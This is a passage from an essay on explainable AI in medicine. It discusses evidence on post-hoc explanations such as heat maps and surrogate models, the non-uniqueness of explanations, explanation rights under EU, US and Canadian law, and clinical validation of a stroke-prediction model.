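The debate about actual and acceptable reasons leaves out whether doctors decide better with explanations than without them. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026, first released as a preprint in 2025), Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring say that doctors sometimes do. Their main evidence is an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used a black box to help them look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Some of the radiologists also saw heat maps highlighting the parts of the image that had most influenced the black box. Those who saw the maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They were more likely to follow the black box when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

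This is good evidence against the claim that post-hoc explanations are useless, since the benefit appeared even though heat maps are only approximate. The result may not carry over to stroke prediction. A radiologist who sees a bright patch on a heat map can check the same part of the X-ray for a lesion, so the map is useful if it directs attention to the right place, even if it describes the network's calculation poorly. A doctor who reads that smoking added 4 points to a patient's risk can confirm that he smokes, but she can't check the 4 points by examining him.

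The experiment also compared having heat maps with not having them. To find out how much non-uniqueness matters, researchers would need to give doctors different but equally faithful explanations of the same predictions. If doctors who read "smoking and diabetes" treated patients differently from doctors who read "age and blood pressure", an arbitrary choice of explanation method would be affecting patients' care.

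Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that explanations can fail to help or even do harm. In one study they cite, people reported about as much trust when given placebo explanations, which contained no real information, as when given genuine ones. In another, explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of looking for more evidence. Explanations have also failed to reveal that a model was relying on a misleading pattern, and in some cases people working with a model did worse with explanations than without.

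Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations from human experts are also often biased and cause overconfidence, yet doctors rely on them in serious cases. That is true, but a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question and usually knows something about the colleague's record. They partly address this difference by suggesting that hospitals combine post-hoc explanations with information about who built the model, how its developers tried to avoid bias, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail.

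Another suggestion is to change how doctors receive explanations. Software could make a doctor wait 30 seconds, or record her own judgment, before it shows her the model's answer. It could also show several explanations at once. The purpose is to make her think before she agrees with the model.

Showing several explanations would at least be more honest than showing only one. If a doctor sees both "age and blood pressure" and "smoking and diabetes", she knows not to tell her patient that smoking was the reason. But she may simply choose the explanation she already believed, much as data scientists in the study by Krishna and colleagues chose the method they already favoured. The display would be more useful if it also let her change an input and rerun the model to find out which explanation was right about her patient.

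### Simplified models and their users

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Andrés Páez defends simple global surrogates by comparing them to scientific "toy models". Boyle's law, for example, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and ignores much about real gases, but students learn from it. Páez thinks a short decision tree can similarly help people understand a black box. He is much less impressed by local methods such as LIME, partly because their explanations can be unstable.

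Páez accepts that many surrogates can be equally accurate. He argues that we can't rank them by how closely their structure resembles that of the black box, and should ask what they enable people to do. On his account, a person understands a model if she can use it successfully and work out what it would do if the facts were different.

The value of a surrogate therefore depends on its user. Páez lists the people with a stake in the diabetes model that Bastani and colleagues explained with a decision tree. Its developers want to find errors, the doctor wants to make a sound recommendation, the patient wants to know which changes would help, and an examiner wants to know whether the model uses any factor that the law forbids. A surrogate that describes blood pressure in detail might serve the doctor well, while the examiner needs one that shows how the model treats men and women.

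Several explanations can therefore be useful together, but not every surrogate is acceptable. A surrogate has to fit the black box's outputs, so Páez goes too far when he attributes the variety of surrogates to the absence of a "known ground truth". His own test also distinguishes good surrogates from bad ones. Someone who relied on the rule "smokes and has diabetes" would wrongly expect the man to stay high-risk if his blood pressure were normal. By Páez's standard, she would have misunderstood the model, even if her rule fit the man's actual result well.

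Páez also supports his point with a remark by Letham and colleagues that interpretable models are generally not unique. But their remark was about models that predict patients' outcomes directly, not about surrogates.

### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions were written for people like the insurer's customer, and they use the word "explanation" loosely. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can ask for human intervention, contest the result and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Hadfield notes that the regulation doesn't define an explanation.

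A stroke prediction will often fall outside these rules because a doctor decides what to do with it. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

In February 2025 the court went further. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

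Both parts of that ruling bear on non-uniqueness. The words "actually applied" are closer to Babic and Cohen's demand for actual reasons than to the view that any legitimate reason will do. Páez hopes that simple surrogates could help organisations comply with the GDPR, but a surrogate that fits only the customer's own result would be a weak basis for describing the principles applied to her. The suggestion about different data concerns something the company can find out by running its model, but it leaves open which changes the company has to try, and a customer's record may have dozens of entries.

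Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right. People can ask whoever used certain high-risk systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that set health insurance prices, decide who is eligible for public healthcare or triage emergency patients. They don't include models that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so the 70-year-old might have this right against his insurer but not against his hospital, even if both used the same model. The Act also requires high-risk systems in general to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output.

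In the United States, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. This condition doesn't give patients a right to an explanation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. A surrogate such as LIME can give a doctor a short list of factors to review, but those factors may not be the basis for the recommendation.

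Canada's Bill C-27 proposed a more specific rule but never became law. It would have required organisations to give the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", which Babic and Cohen read as a demand for actual reasons. Even this wording would have allowed more than one explanation, because the principal factor can change with the reference patient.

None of these rules specifies a method, a reference patient or a neighbourhood, so whoever supplies the explanation chooses them and may have an interest in the choice. Suppose the insurer measured the man's blood pressure carelessly and wants to avoid questions about it. If it compares him with a younger man who has high blood pressure, it can truthfully report that age accounts for the whole difference. A comparison with an older man who has normal blood pressure would have attributed the whole difference to blood pressure,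 and the customer might have asked for a new reading.

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that the people who supply explanations and the people who ask for them often have opposing interests. Post-hoc methods leave so many choices open that suppliers can select an explanation that suits them, and the recipients usually can't tell. Bordt and colleagues concluded that these methods can't achieve the transparency the law is meant to bring about.

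That conclusion is strongest where the supplier controls both the explanation and access to the model. A regulator could limit the supplier's freedom by fixing the reference patient in advance, or by requiring the insurer to alter each entry that a customer can change or dispute and report what happens to the prediction. The man would then learn how his blood pressure affected the prediction, even if the insurer would rather not tell him. An independent body could run the same tests, which would also protect him from false reports by the insurer.

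Other critics think the law should put less emphasis on individual explanations. Gillis and Simons argue that the debate over a right to explanation under the GDPR is misguided, and that the legal question should be who has to justify what to whom. They favour holding whole systems accountable over giving individuals technical explanations. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes.

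### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Judging a medical model by its outcomes would mean clinical validation, or testing whether its predictions are accurate and whether patients do better when doctors use it. London gives the example of aspirin, and Babic and colleagues give paracetamol, as drugs that doctors trust without fully understanding them. That trust comes from trials, regulators and long experience, and it would not be the same if people believed the regulator did not care about their safety.

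Understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Fully understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less.

To validate the stroke model, researchers would first follow patients to see whether about 200 of every 1,000 people given a 20% prediction have a stroke. They could then run a trial in which some randomly chosen clinics use the model and others don't, and count the strokes in each group. Neither step uses an explanation, so non-uniqueness isn't a problem. The trial would also measure how using the model affects patients' health, which even a perfectly faithful explanation cannot show.

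The comparison with drugs has limits. A paracetamol tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model can become less accurate when the patients, the equipment or the way staff record information changes. Developers may also update it after the trial. Hospitals would therefore have to keep checking its predictions. Babic and colleagues themselves warn that institutions can abuse people's trust.

Validation can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of stroke for 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have strokes. The predictions look accurate. But among the 500 patients who see a doctor regularly, 50 have strokes, compared with 150 among the 500 who don't. The real risks are 10% and 30%, so the model overestimates risk for the first group and underestimates it for the second. Researchers would discover this if they thought to compare the two groups.

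Researchers can use an explanation to decide what to check in a model. A physician who saw the odd rule about nail infections in Bastani and colleagues' surrogate tree thought of recent visits to a doctor. The next step would be to check the model's accuracy separately for patients who had and hadn't recently seen a doctor. If a surrogate is used only to suggest such checks, it does no harm that another surrogate, fitted just as well, would have suggested different ones, because researchers can do both.
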